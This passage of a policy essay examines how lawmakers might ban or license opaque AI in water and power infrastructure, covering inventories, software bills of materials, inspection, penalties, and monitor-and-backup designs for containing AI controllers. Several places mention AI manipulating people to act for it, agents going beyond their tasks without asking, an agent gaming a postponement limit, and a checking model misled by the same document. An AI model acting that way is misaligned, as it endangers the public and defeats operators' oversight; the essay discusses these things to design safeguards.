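The time people take to approve proposals is better evidence. If a proper check takes six minutes and the typical approval takes eight seconds, the dispatcher is not checking. Staff could defeat this test by leaving each proposal open while they do something else, so an inspector would also need to know how often they catch errors planted in the proposals. One common controller design acts unless somebody objects within a set time, such as 60 seconds. Drafters can prevent vendors from selling such a controller as decision support by stating that silence is not approval.

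Under a behavioural test, whether the software was legal would depend on how carefully control room operators used it. The vendor could not know this at the time of sale, so the duty would have to fall on the utility.

AI can also affect equipment through people who do not think they are approving anything. A contractor may mistake an email from the maintenance agent for a manager's instruction. According to The Future Society, participants in the London roundtable worried that a capable model without access to infrastructure might deliberately persuade or manipulate people into acting for it.

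An engineer might also use a language model to write the program for a conventional pressure controller. She checks and installs the code, and the controller then runs for ten years without any AI in it. All three clauses permit this, which is reasonable if she can check the code as thoroughly as she could check a colleague's. But if she overlooks a mistake, the faulty code could affect the equipment thousands of times without further approval.

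### Finding the AI

American regulators are only beginning to find out where utilities use AI. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's commission had opened a formal inquiry, which asked electricity, gas and water companies how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning.

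On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days. Officials want to know which types of AI the utilities use and how they use them, and will then consider what regulations the state needs (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The regulators cited the risks of a "growing dependency" on AI (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked his state's regulator for a similar review. He said his office knew that utilities were using AI but that the extent was not public (WSHU, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026). In his petition, he also asks about human oversight of each system and about outside vendors.

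Federal experience suggests that the first lists will contain errors. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 20 agencies' AI inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

The Small Business Administration, which supports small companies with loans, did worse. Federal rules required it to publish an AI inventory for every year from 2021 to 2024, but it published its first only in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its officials believed they had no AI to report between 2021 and 2023. ExecutiveGov reported that they compiled a list in 2024 but kept it internal, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. By then, a senator had asked why the agency omitted uses that its officials had described in public,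 such as fraud detection.

These agencies faced little penalty for reporting AI. A utility that reported a banned system would be admitting an offence, so it would have a reason to classify borderline software as something else. Lists also go out of date quickly. GAO counted 571 reported uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. A legislature that wanted honest reports could first require an inventory, with no penalty for what it contains, and start the ban later.

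### Where infrastructure ends

A water utility depends on a telecoms network to carry its readings and perhaps on a cloud company to store its schedules. If the law covered only systems on the utility's premises, the utility could avoid it by moving its pump controller to a rented server. Extending the law to every supplier would mean regulating AI across much of the economy.

Drafters could instead apply the ban to any system whose output reaches the equipment without human approval, wherever that system runs. The ban would then cover a pump controller in the cloud, but not a neural network that the telecoms company uses to route traffic. It would therefore offer no protection if that neural network failed and cut the link to a hundred pumping stations.

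Restricting where AI runs does not keep it out either. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the US national laboratory NLR, states that NERC's security standards for the high-voltage grid currently allow no cloud service. The laboratory's answer is a language model that runs on the grid operator's own premises and is small enough for a laptop. This removes the dependence on an outside server, but the model is still just as opaque.

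Jurisdiction also limits enforcement. A state inspector may have no right to examine a server in another country, and CISA warns that a foreign supplier may have to obey its own government's instructions even when they conflict with the utility's interests.

### Features nobody announced

A utility can acquire AI without deciding to, because vendors build it into OT devices. CISA notes that these features may need an internet connection, and it expects more sophisticated devices that use AI for "engineering and modifying control". CSDET's *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, from a group at Idaho National Laboratory, describes an analysis of how vendors put AI into the main software for managing grids. The capabilities vary by platform, so a regulator who knows only what type of software a control room has bought cannot infer which AI capabilities it has.

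A software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product's software, would help an engineer check for neural networks. If an update added a library for running neural networks to a valve controller's list, the engineer would know to ask why. The list might not show whether the network only displays a forecast or also moves the valve. A vendor could also keep the library off the list by writing the network's arithmetic as a few dozen lines of ordinary code.

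Governments are still working out what such a list should contain for AI. In 2025 CISA treated the minimum contents as the same for AI as for any other software. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, says AI may need additional elements. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published minimum elements specifically for AI, which cover a system's components and the other software it depends on. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), from France's cyber security agency, ANSSI, says the document will probably change as the technology develops. The guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), so a utility now gets such a list only if its contract or a law requires one.

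An inspector could also watch a device's network traffic. This would reveal a feature that sends readings to the vendor's cloud, but not a small model that runs entirely inside the device. The most practical rule may be to require vendors to declare AI features, penalize those that don't, and protect employees who report undeclared ones.

### Models that change

An inspector approves a particular version of a model, so she needs to know whether the plant still runs it. She can compute a cryptographic hash of the approved file, which is a short string of characters, and compare it with the hash of the file the plant is running. If the vendor has changed even one weight, the two hashes will almost certainly differ. Participants in the London roundtable made a related recommendation, that developers make tamper-proof commitments about their systems before deployment.

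A fingerprint shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters. If a utility runs 30 models and the vendors retrain each one monthly, it has 360 new versions a year to assess. Mondaq notes that frequent updates already make it harder for generating companies to meet NERC's rules on managing changes. A regulator could let the utility install minor updates after a fixed set of tests, but would then have to decide what counts as minor.

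The fingerprint of a model that keeps learning while it runs might change every few minutes. Participants in London discussed banning such live updates for advanced models. That ban would be easier to enforce than any of the three clauses, because the inspector would only have to compare two fingerprints.

Hosted language models are the hardest case. The maintenance agent may send its requests to a model on the developer's servers, so the utility would have no model file to check. The utility would have to rely on the developer's assurance that the model had not changed, or on a contract that kept one version available for a fixed period.

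An unchanged model can also become less safe. CISA warns of drift, in which a model loses accuracy because conditions no longer match its training data. If the city builds a new district, the pump controller has to handle flows unlike any in its training data, though its fingerprint has not changed since approval. The inspector would have to repeat the performance tests as well as the file check.

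### Who would inspect

The inspector would need the right to enter the control room, read the logs, and obtain a copy of the software to run on test cases. She would also need access to information that vendors regard as trade secrets, and enough knowledge of pumps and machine learning to judge it. Few people have both kinds of expertise, and regulators would compete with the companies they regulate to hire them.

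The number of sites is a bigger problem. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. Visiting each one every five years would mean 10,000 inspections a year. If an inspector could complete 20 thorough inspections a year, the country would need 500 inspectors for water alone.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has already struggled with the simpler task of regulating cyber security at water systems. In March 2023 it told states to include cyber security in their routine inspections of these systems. Three states sued, a court suspended the order, and the agency withdrew it that October. In May 2024 the agency reported that more than 70% of the water systems its inspectors had visited since the previous September violated basic legal requirements on security and emergency planning. Some still used default passwords. A utility that fails to meet such basic requirements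 is unlikely to have an accurate record of the neural networks in its equipment.

A legislature could exempt small operators. More than nine in ten American community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer, but the rest serve about four-fifths of the customers, so an exemption at that size would greatly reduce the number of sites covered and still protect most people. It would also leave thousands of towns outside the law, including many that cannot afford a specialist to question a vendor's claims. For those towns, the regulator could test a controller once, instead of inspecting every site that uses it, and publish a list of approved versions.

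Private ownership need not prevent inspection, since regulators already license private power companies and set many of their prices. However, federal law might pre-empt a state's attempt to regulate AI in private grids.

### Old systems, penalties and waivers

Legislators would have to decide whether a ban covers systems already in use. Removing them is risky because engineers would have to replace working controls in a plant that cannot simply close, and the new controls will have faults of their own. A permanent exemption would encourage utilities to keep old systems running and leave the public exposed to them. A legislature might instead set a short deadline for removing systems that perform the most dangerous functions and allow the rest until the utility next replaces the equipment.

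Fines deter only if they outweigh what the utility gains by breaking the law. If G is the yearly gain, p the chance that inspectors detect the system in that year, and F the fine, then a utility that cares only about money will comply when

p × F > G

If the pump controller saves $100,000 a year and the chance of detection is 5%, the fine would have to exceed $2 million to deter its use. For a city waterworks, the customers whom the law protects would end up paying it. If the chance of detection rose to 50%, a fine of just over $200,000 would be enough. A regulator could also order the utility to switch the system off, hold a manager personally responsible, or penalise a vendor that concealed the AI.

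Penalties should also depend on intent, because a utility may not know what its vendor installed. NERC already considers a company's compliance record, whether it reported its own violation and whether it cooperated with the investigation, according to Mondaq. Similar leniency under a ban would encourage utilities to report AI they find in purchased equipment.

Every workable ban would also need waivers, for instance to keep a plant running when its conventional controller fails. California's SB 833 shows the risk of letting an agency decide for itself when an exception applies. A stricter waiver would come from the regulator, cover one system and one function, expire on a fixed date, and appear in a public register unless publication would help attackers.

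### What a ban would cost

The cost of a ban is the difference in value between the forbidden system and the best permitted alternative, plus the cost of switching. Utilities rarely publish the figures needed to calculate it, and many of the available figures come from companies that sell the technology.

Weather forecasting has some of the best public measurements of how AI compares with conventional models. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a neural network into regular operation beside its physics-based model, and reported that the network was up to 20% better on some measures. In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, introduced an AI model that needed 0.3% of the computing power of its conventional counterpart. NOAA reported that the AI model was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical storms, which matters a great deal to a grid operator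 preparing for one.

Electricity companies use weather forecasts to predict demand and the output of wind and solar plants. A strict technique clause might forbid them from using a neural network's forecast, even one from a public weather service. The function clause would allow these forecasts, because a forecast doesn't change any equipment.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, claims that machine learning has "proven" its ability to improve real-time decisions, demand response and the management of maintenance risks. This is an operator's judgement rather than a measurement, though it carries more weight than an advertisement. To estimate what a ban would cost, ERCOT would have to compare its neural forecasts with the best interpretable ones for the same days and convert the difference in error into the cost of reserves and fuel.

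A vendor's accuracy figure for leak detection can be nearly meaningless. Suppose a vendor advertises software that correctly classifies 92% of leaking pipes and 92% of sound ones. In a network of 1,000 pipe sections with 20 leaks, it would flag about 18 leaks and 78 sound pipes, so about four out of five excavations would find nothing. A utility can also look for leaks by measuring the flow into a district at about 3 a.m., when customers use little water, and this method is simple and fully interpretable. The useful figure is how many more leaks the AI finds than this method does for the same number of excavations. An advisory system would keep that gain, since a crew has to dig anyway.

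CISA's guidance mentions a 25% reduction in downtime and a 15% reduction in maintenance costs for a generator, but these are targets in a fictional example. A model that predicts failures could keep most of its value if it were limited to giving advice, because a maintenance planner usually has days or weeks to decide.

The function clause could be expensive in closed-loop control. The clearest measurements are older and come from outside public utilities. In 2022, researchers at Google's DeepMind and at Trane, a maker of cooling equipment, reported that a controller trained by reinforcement learning cut energy use by about 9% and 13% in live trials at two sites. The figures are the developers' own, and cooling a building is less dangerous than running a water supply.

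Suppose the pump controller does about as well and saves 10% of a plant's $1 million annual electricity bill. If it adjusts the pumps every five minutes, it makes 105,120 changes a year. At one minute per approval, human review would take 1,752 hours, roughly a full-time job, and would probably use up most of the $100,000 saving. A conventional optimiser that proposes a plan every six hours would need only 1,460 approvals a year. If it saved 7%, the ban would cost the plant $30,000 a year plus the review time. A plant with no such alternative would lose closer to the full $100,000.

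### Other bans and licences

Supporters can reply that governments often ban dangerous things without a perfect definition. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, note that American regulators banned lawn darts in 1988 after only a few deaths, and later banned powdered medical gloves. They argue that an assessment of an AI system is meaningful only if it can lead to a decision not to use the system, as an environmental assessment can for a project.

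The examples support acting before disasters accumulate, but they are a weak guide to enforcement because lawn darts are easy to recognise, hospitals could switch to powder-free gloves, and neither product changes after sale. Randolph and Rotenberg also mention cars, which regulators test and inspect rather than ban, an approach that may be closer to what infrastructure needs.

Removing Chinese equipment from telecoms networks is a harder test, because it was already installed in critical infrastructure. In 2020 the British government told mobile operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove all of it by the end of 2027. It later extended an interim deadline for the most sensitive part of the networks by 11 months, to December 2023. In the United States, Congress provided $1.9 billion to help smaller carriers replace Huawei and ZTE equipment. By 2022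 the telecoms regulator had put the eligible costs at $4.98 billion, but Congress did not authorise the remaining $3.08 billion until December 2024.

These bans were imprecise because they covered both safe and unsafe equipment from the named companies. They still stopped new purchases, and operators could buy replacements from Ericsson, Nokia and others. Regulators also had the great advantage of being able to identify a product by its supplier's name. Even so, in October 2025 the US regulator had to extend its restrictions to devices that contain components from the listed companies. An AI ban would face that problem from the start, because neural networks carry no label and come from thousands of developers. The comparison suggests that a legislature should stop new installations first, expect removal to take years, and decide in advance who will pay.

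Supporters have a stronger reply, which is to propose a moratorium with licensed exceptions. The law would forbid AI to act on critical equipment until the operator proved a particular use safe, so the public would not be exposed to a new system while its safety was in doubt. The law could define AI broadly, because safe uses caught by the definition could still be licensed. A vendor that disputed whether its product was AI could apply for a licence anyway.

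A long-standing US rule lets a nuclear plant's owner make some changes without asking the regulator first, but only after assessing them against eight criteria. Under one of these, the owner must obtain a licence amendment if the change could make safety equipment malfunction with a different result from any already analysed. The rule does not define AI, but it would still cover an owner who replaced a conventional controller with a learned one. The owner would have to show that the new controller could not fail in a new way. Otherwise, the regulator would decide whether to allow the change.

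That arrangement depends on a regulator with far more resources than most. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had around 2,800 employees in recent years for 94 operating power reactors and its other duties, and its inspectors work permanently at the plants. A general moratorium would involve many more sites. If each of about 3,000 American electricity companies applied for ten licences and each application took 40 hours to review, the reviews would take 1.2 million hours, or a year's work for nearly 700 people. Limiting the moratorium to systems that act on equipment would exempt most forecasting and advisory systems. Licensing a product once for many sites would reduce the work further, although each utility would still have to show that its plant matched the conditions of the licence.

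Participants in London discussed another way to add capacity, in which governments set the safety requirements and license independent private organisations to check compliance. They cited UL Solutions, which certifies the safety of electrical and other products. Private certifiers could hire specialists faster than a state commission, but they might be lenient with the companies that pay them. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. A legislature could reduce this conflict of interest by having the regulator assign each certifier and collect the fee, and by withdrawing the licence of any certifier that repeatedly passed systems that failed.

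## Limiting what an AI system may do instead of banning it

A regulator could more easily license an opaque controller if the plant stayed safe whatever the controller did. Engineers can work towards that by leaving the AI as it is and surrounding it with simple parts that limit its effects. They then only have to prove that the simple parts work, which is much easier than understanding a neural network. The water plant already has one such part, the local equipment that rejects any pressure set-point outside 3 to 5 bar.

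### A monitor and a proven backup

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system that predicts collisions with the ground then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce run-time assurance, in which a monitor overrides commands that would lead to harm. The same method works when the controller is a neural network instead of a pilot, because the monitor requires only the aircraft's state and the command, not an explanation of how the controller chose it.

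The simplex architecture is a common form of run-time assurance. An advanced controller, which may be opaque, normally runs the plant, with a simple backup that engineers have proved safe. A monitor keeps checking whether the backup could still hold the plant within its limits if it took over. If the next command would make that impossible, the backup takes control. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. The aircraft's main controller is complex and highly optimised, and a second one, based on the simpler control laws of the 747, keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits.

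The backup has to take over before the plant reaches a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. A plant is therefore safe only if it is within its limits now and the backup can keep it there.

The backup can be much less capable than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup only has to maintain or restore safety, so a simple pumping schedule would be enough, even if it wasted electricity. The proof also does not depend on the AI, so the utility does not have to repeat it even if the vendor retrains the network every month.

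Hobbs and colleagues also describe drawbacks. A monitor and a backup add cost, and they can themselves fail or be attacked. Any proof relies on a mathematical model of the plant and no longer holds if the plant departs too far from that model. Someone must also verify the monitor. They advise against the design where a simple controller alone would meet the requirements.

Researchers have since loosened the original design, in which the backup keeps control permanently after a handover. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the neural controller take control again and retrains it while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks at run time, so even the backup can be a neural network. Both changes make the design more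 useful but leave a regulator with less to inspect before the plant starts. A utility could keep the stricter version and let a person decide when the AI resumes control.

### Shutdown systems and narrow connections

A safety shutdown system should not share a computer, network or sensor with the AI, as backup controllers often do. A plant's pressure trip, for example, needs its own sensor, logic and means of stopping the pumps, and nobody should be able to reprogram it over the network the AI uses. In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant and tried to install their own code. Someone had left the controllers' key switches in the position that allows programming. The attempt failed only because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

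CISA's advice on one-way data transfer out of operational technology includes an audited holding area. A data diode enforces the direction in hardware, for instance with an optical fibre that has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other. An attacker who took over the load forecaster could then falsify its forecasts but not send anything into the control network.

A learned controller needs a return path, but a very narrow one is enough. If the local equipment accepts only numbers from 1.20 to 2.00 with two decimal places, an attacker who fully controls the AI can send it only 81 different values.

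### One bad command, barrier by barrier

Suppose that an AI system sets how much chlorine the water plant adds. The normal dose is 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/l). Impurities use up 0.7, which leaves 0.8 to protect the water in the pipes. Dosed water takes 20 minutes to pass through a contact tank to the analysers. The plant has four barriers:

- *Band:* the local dosing controller keeps the dose between 1.2 and 2.0 mg/l.
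- *Rate limit:* the same controller changes the dose by at most 0.01 mg/l per minute.
- *Monitor:* if the reading reaches 1.2 mg/l, a conventional controller takes over and returns the dose to 1.5.
- *Trip:* if a separate analyser reads above 2.5 mg/l or below 0.3, the trip stops the chlorine pump and closes the plant's outlet.

One night, a fault makes the AI request 15 mg/l instead of 1.5. The local controller cuts the request to 2.0, and the rate limit spreads the increase over 50 minutes. The reading starts to rise after 20 minutes and reaches 1.2 after an hour, when the conventional controller takes over. The reading then peaks at 1.3 as the last of the overdosed water passes. The water stays fit to drink, since the US limit for chlorine is 4 mg/l as an annual average.

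The other barriers matter when one has failed:

| What has failed | Highest dose (mg/l) | What ends the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | The band, after 50 minutes |
| The band, because an engineer typed 20 instead of 2.0 | 2.1 | The monitor, after 60 minutes |
| The band and the monitor | 3.4 | The trip, after 190 minutes |
| The band, the rate limit and the monitor | 15 | The trip, after 20 minutes |

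In the last case, the contact tank is full of heavily overdosed water, which staff must drain. The separate analyser must be far enough upstream of the outlet for the valve to close before that water arrives. The trip must close the outlet as well as stop the pump, because stopping only the pump would send undisinfected water to the town.

The monitor's threshold depends on the rate limit. If s is the fastest permitted change and τ is the delay in the tank, the water behind the analyser can contain up to sτ more chlorine than the reading shows. To keep the peak at or below L, the handover must come at

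L − sτ

With L at 1.4, s at 0.01 and τ at 20, the threshold is 1.2 mg/l. If the AI could change the dose five times as fast, the threshold would have to be 0.4 mg/l. The normal reading of 0.8 mg/l is above that, so the AI could never be in control.

A similar command reached a real plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021. It raised the set-point for lye, which makes water less acidic, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, and an operator saw the change and reversed it. Officials blamed a hacker, but a former city manager later said it was probably an employee's mistake. A fixed band would have stopped the command in either case.

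### Proving limits on the network itself

Engineers can sometimes also use formal verification to prove a limit on what the neural network will output. This calculates a range that the output cannot leave for any input within stated bounds, though the range may be far wider than that of the network's actual outputs. The simplest method tracks the range of each unit separately. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but separate tracking gives a range of −1 to 1. Treating x from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1 as separate cases narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5. Further splits narrow it more but take more computing time.

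Researchers have applied such methods to model grids. A grid's size is given in buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) presented what they believed was the first such framework for power systems and demonstrated it on grids of 9, 14 and 162 buses. In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) reached 300 buses and found that the guaranteed worst case could be ten times as bad as the worst that conventional methods found.

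*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) covers grids of up to 793 buses. Its neural networks imitate a conventional grid optimiser, and the fastest was about 60,000 times as fast as the optimiser. The researchers trained some networks normally and others with a penalty for the worst violation that the verification software could not rule out. The table shows how far the voltage could go outside its permitted range, as a percentage of normal voltage, for the networks that predict voltages directly.

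| Grid model | Worst in 5,000 tests, with penalty | Verified ceiling, ordinary training | Verified ceiling, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0% | 344% | 13% |
| 118 buses | 2% | 132% | 38% |
| 300 buses | 8% | 273% | 37% |
| 793 buses | 5% | 5,300% | 35% |

"Verified" here means that the researchers have an upper limit on the worst violation, but that limit is still too high for use. The true worst case on the largest grid could be anywhere from 5% to 35%, and 35% on a 400-kilovolt line is 140 kilovolts. The results also cover only demand between 60% and 100% of its nominal level, on a grid with a fixed layout, and do not yet cover limits on how fast generators can change their output. Models of large national grids can have many thousands of buses.

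Giraud and colleagues note that operators can simply clamp a generator's set-point to its permitted range. Voltages and line flows depend on the whole grid, so no local device can clamp them in the same way. Verification would therefore be most valuable for voltages and line flows, where a fixed band is hardest to apply.

### Where an envelope fails

Two actions that are each permitted can be harmful together. Disinfection depends on the chlorine concentration multiplied by the contact time. Suppose the plant needs this product to be at least 6. The normal dose leaves 0.8 mg/l for 20 minutes, which gives 16. The lowest permitted dose leaves 0.5 mg/l, which gives 10. If the pump controller doubles the flow, the contact time halves and the normal dose gives 8. Together, the two changes give 5, and the town gets poorly disinfected water even though each controller stayed within its limits. Engineers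 can add a limit on the product, but they have to anticipate the problem first. A plant with 40 adjustable settings has 780 pairs to consider and 9,880 groups of three.

The limits themselves can be wrong. If the river carries more organic matter in late summer, which uses up 1.3 mg/l of chlorine instead of 0.7, a permitted dose of 1.2 leaves none. If an algal bloom uses up 2.0, the band blocks the increase that the water needs. The trip would then close the outlet, which keeps people from drinking underchlorinated water but cuts off their supply once the storage tanks are empty. CISA suggests that operators may move from fixed thresholds to anomaly detection software as their processes mature. Such software could adapt to the season, but if it is a neural network, the utility would be relying on one opaque system to check another.

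A fault in a shared sensor can make several barriers fail at once. Suppose the local limits fail to stop one bad command in 1,000, the monitor misses one in 100 and the trip misses one in 500. If these failures are independent, one bad command in 50 million gets past all three. If the monitor and the trip read the same analyser, and it is faulty one day in 200, the figure is at least one in 200,000. The risk is greater still if the AI also relies on that analyser, because a reading frozen at a low value would make the AI raise the dose and prevent the monitor and the trip from detecting the result. The band would still hold, because it does not depend on any reading.

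Sites can also cause harm together even when each stays within its own limits. Suppose 300 industrial sites, such as large pumping stations and cold stores, install the same energy-saving controller, and each is allowed to shift its electricity use by up to 5 MW. If the price drops at midnight and they all increase their use by the full 5 MW at once, demand jumps by 1,500 MW, which affects the grid much like the sudden loss of a large power station.

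Britain's grid operator, NESO, must hold reserves against the loss of the largest single source of supply. Watt-Logic's *NESO cutting exports during a low frequency event may come back to bite us in winter* (2026), a blog post, puts that source at 1,400 MW, which is 100 MW less than the 300 sites could add. However, Britain's planning standard also has a limit of 1,800 MW for rarer losses, and reserves on that scale would cover the jump. Less of that reserve would be left over if the demand forecast was already wrong, and Watt-Logic calculates that day-ahead forecasts have missed by 800 MW on average in 2026.

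A sudden jump in demand lowers the grid's frequency, and inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, slows the fall. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025) assesses the grid at a minimum inertia of 102 gigavolt-ampere seconds. For a shortfall of P gigawatts on a 50-hertz grid, the initial fall in hertz per second is

50P / (2 × 102)

With a shortfall of 1.5 gigawatts and no response, the frequency would fall at about 0.37 hertz per second, dropping from 50 hertz to the normal legal minimum of 49.5 in less than a second and a half. Automatic reserves would begin to act in that time, which is too short for a person to respond.

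Small sites contributed to an emergency on 9 August 2019, when two large generators and many small ones disconnected at almost the same time after a lightning strike. The event affected more than a million customers and led to the annual reports on frequency risk, according to Ofgem's *SQSS FRCR 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

If each of the 300 controllers waited for a random time of up to 30 minutes, demand would rise by about 50 MW per minute instead. The delay has to be in the local equipment, where a faulty update to the AI cannot remove it. Each site's owner could correctly conclude that 5 MW is harmless, so a grid operator or regulator would have to count the sites that share a controller and set a limit for all of them together.

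### Why agents are harder to confine

Chemists know which doses of chlorine are harmful, and an analyser can measure the result. The maintenance agent's actions are much harder to express as a number. Suppose the utility lets it postpone any inspection by up to seven days. The agent could postpone the same inspection every week for ten weeks without exceeding its limit, and the cracked valve would still be in service. A better rule would forbid the agent to schedule any inspection more than seven days after a date set by engineers. An ordinary scheduling program can enforce that rule without any information about how the agent works.

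No such rule is possible for the agent's messages, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may also chain tools or actions in sequences nobody anticipated. One safeguard it suggests is a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. This may catch some mistakes. But if the second agent is also a language model, the same document may mislead both, so the second agent is not the simple, proven part that the simplex design requires.

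An agent has no obvious backup controller either. The guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. That works well for ordering parts, provided the agent detects the uncertainty. But agents in the 2026 incidents went far beyond their tasks without asking anyone. Stopping can also do damage, for example halfway through a server update.

The guidance recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how people, software and equipment interact instead of checking each part alone. For the maintenance agent, engineers could start with a valve failing in service and work backwards to the causes. They would find that cancelling an inspection, delaying it or never scheduling it all lead to that failure. The utility could then protect the inspection dates with a fixed rule and deny the agent any access for which the utility cannot find such a rule.

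### Running the plant without the AI

Most of these barriers require another way to run the plant when the AI is unavailable. CISA advises operators to include AI failures, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, in their existing safety and incident procedures, but it does not say how often to test them.

A modern utility can still recover from an attack by switching to manual control. In December 2015 attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to operate the substations by hand. They could do this because the manual controls still worked and the crews knew how to use them.

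The value of a manual fallback depends on how often a utility tests it. Suppose a problem that nobody notices, such as a seized valve or the departure of the only person who knew the procedure, makes manual operation impossible once every five years on average. The fallback would be unavailable about 10% of the time with annual tests, but less than 1% of the time with monthly tests. Skills fade gradually, so operators also need regular practice between tests.

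Disconnecting the AI can be cheap. If the learned pump controller saves $100,000 a year, a day without it costs about $274 in electricity, and four full test days a year cost about $1,100. The larger expense is keeping the conventional controller in repair and enough trained staff on each shift. If a utility dismissed those staff to save money, disconnecting the AI could interrupt supply. On a driverless railway, disconnecting the braking camera may stop the trains unless the operator keeps some staff who can drive them. Before approving an AI system, and again each year, a regulator should therefore ask what a week without it would cost.

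### Safety cases and stepwise authority

A law could require all this through a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British regulations have required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, following a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people. For AI, the law could require the operator to show that the equipment stays safe whatever the AI outputs. Like certification, this approach would not require anyone to define opacity first.

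An inspector could test that claim without examining the network. She would disconnect the AI from a simulated copy of the plant, send the most harmful commands she could devise, and check that the barriers held. She would then repeat the test with each barrier disabled in turn. The case would also need to list the sensors that barriers share, the other sites that use the same controller, and the results from the most recent day the plant ran without the AI.

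The operator could earn authority for the AI in steps. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this for agents, with continuous evaluation to decide when to extend an agent's access and when to withdraw it. For the chlorine controller, the steps might be:

| Stage | What the AI may do | What the utility must show before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Calculate doses that nobody uses, from data sent over a one-way link | Three months of comparisons with the actual doses |
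| Advice | Propose doses for an operator to enter | A record of the proposals staff rejected, and why |
| Narrow control | Set doses from 1.4 to 1.6 mg/l while staff are present | An explanation for every handover, and a full day run without the AI |
| Full band | Set doses from 1.2 to 2.0 mg/l at any hour | Nothing further, but permission lapses without an annual review |

Three months in shadow mode is about 2,200 hours. If the AI has no failures in that time, the 3/n rule excludes, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 730 hours. The case for letting the AI act therefore has to depend mainly on the barriers.

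A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that caused the fire. A utility whose AI has run for years without an accident could make the same mistake.

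Opponents of opaque AI can object that such a procedure lets it in gradually, without any step that looks like a decision to entrust a water supply to a system nobody understands. Because the band limits the savings, each good year becomes an argument for widening it. A band that grows by 10% a year doubles in just over seven years. Meanwhile, experienced operators retire and the conventional controller ages, so disconnecting the AI becomes more expensive and the regulator finds it harder to refuse the next request.

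A law could slow this down by requiring a new hazard analysis each time the AI's limits are widened, since a good record within narrow limits is weak evidence of safety within wider ones. It could also suspend the AI's authority automatically when a plant fails a fallback test, and set outer limits that no regulator may relax, which would amount to a partial ban. Like a ban, these conditions need competent inspectors, and a regulator under pressure from the industry might enforce neither. But an inspector can test a trip in an afternoon, while she might never find a banned neural network that a vendor has hidden in a valve controller.
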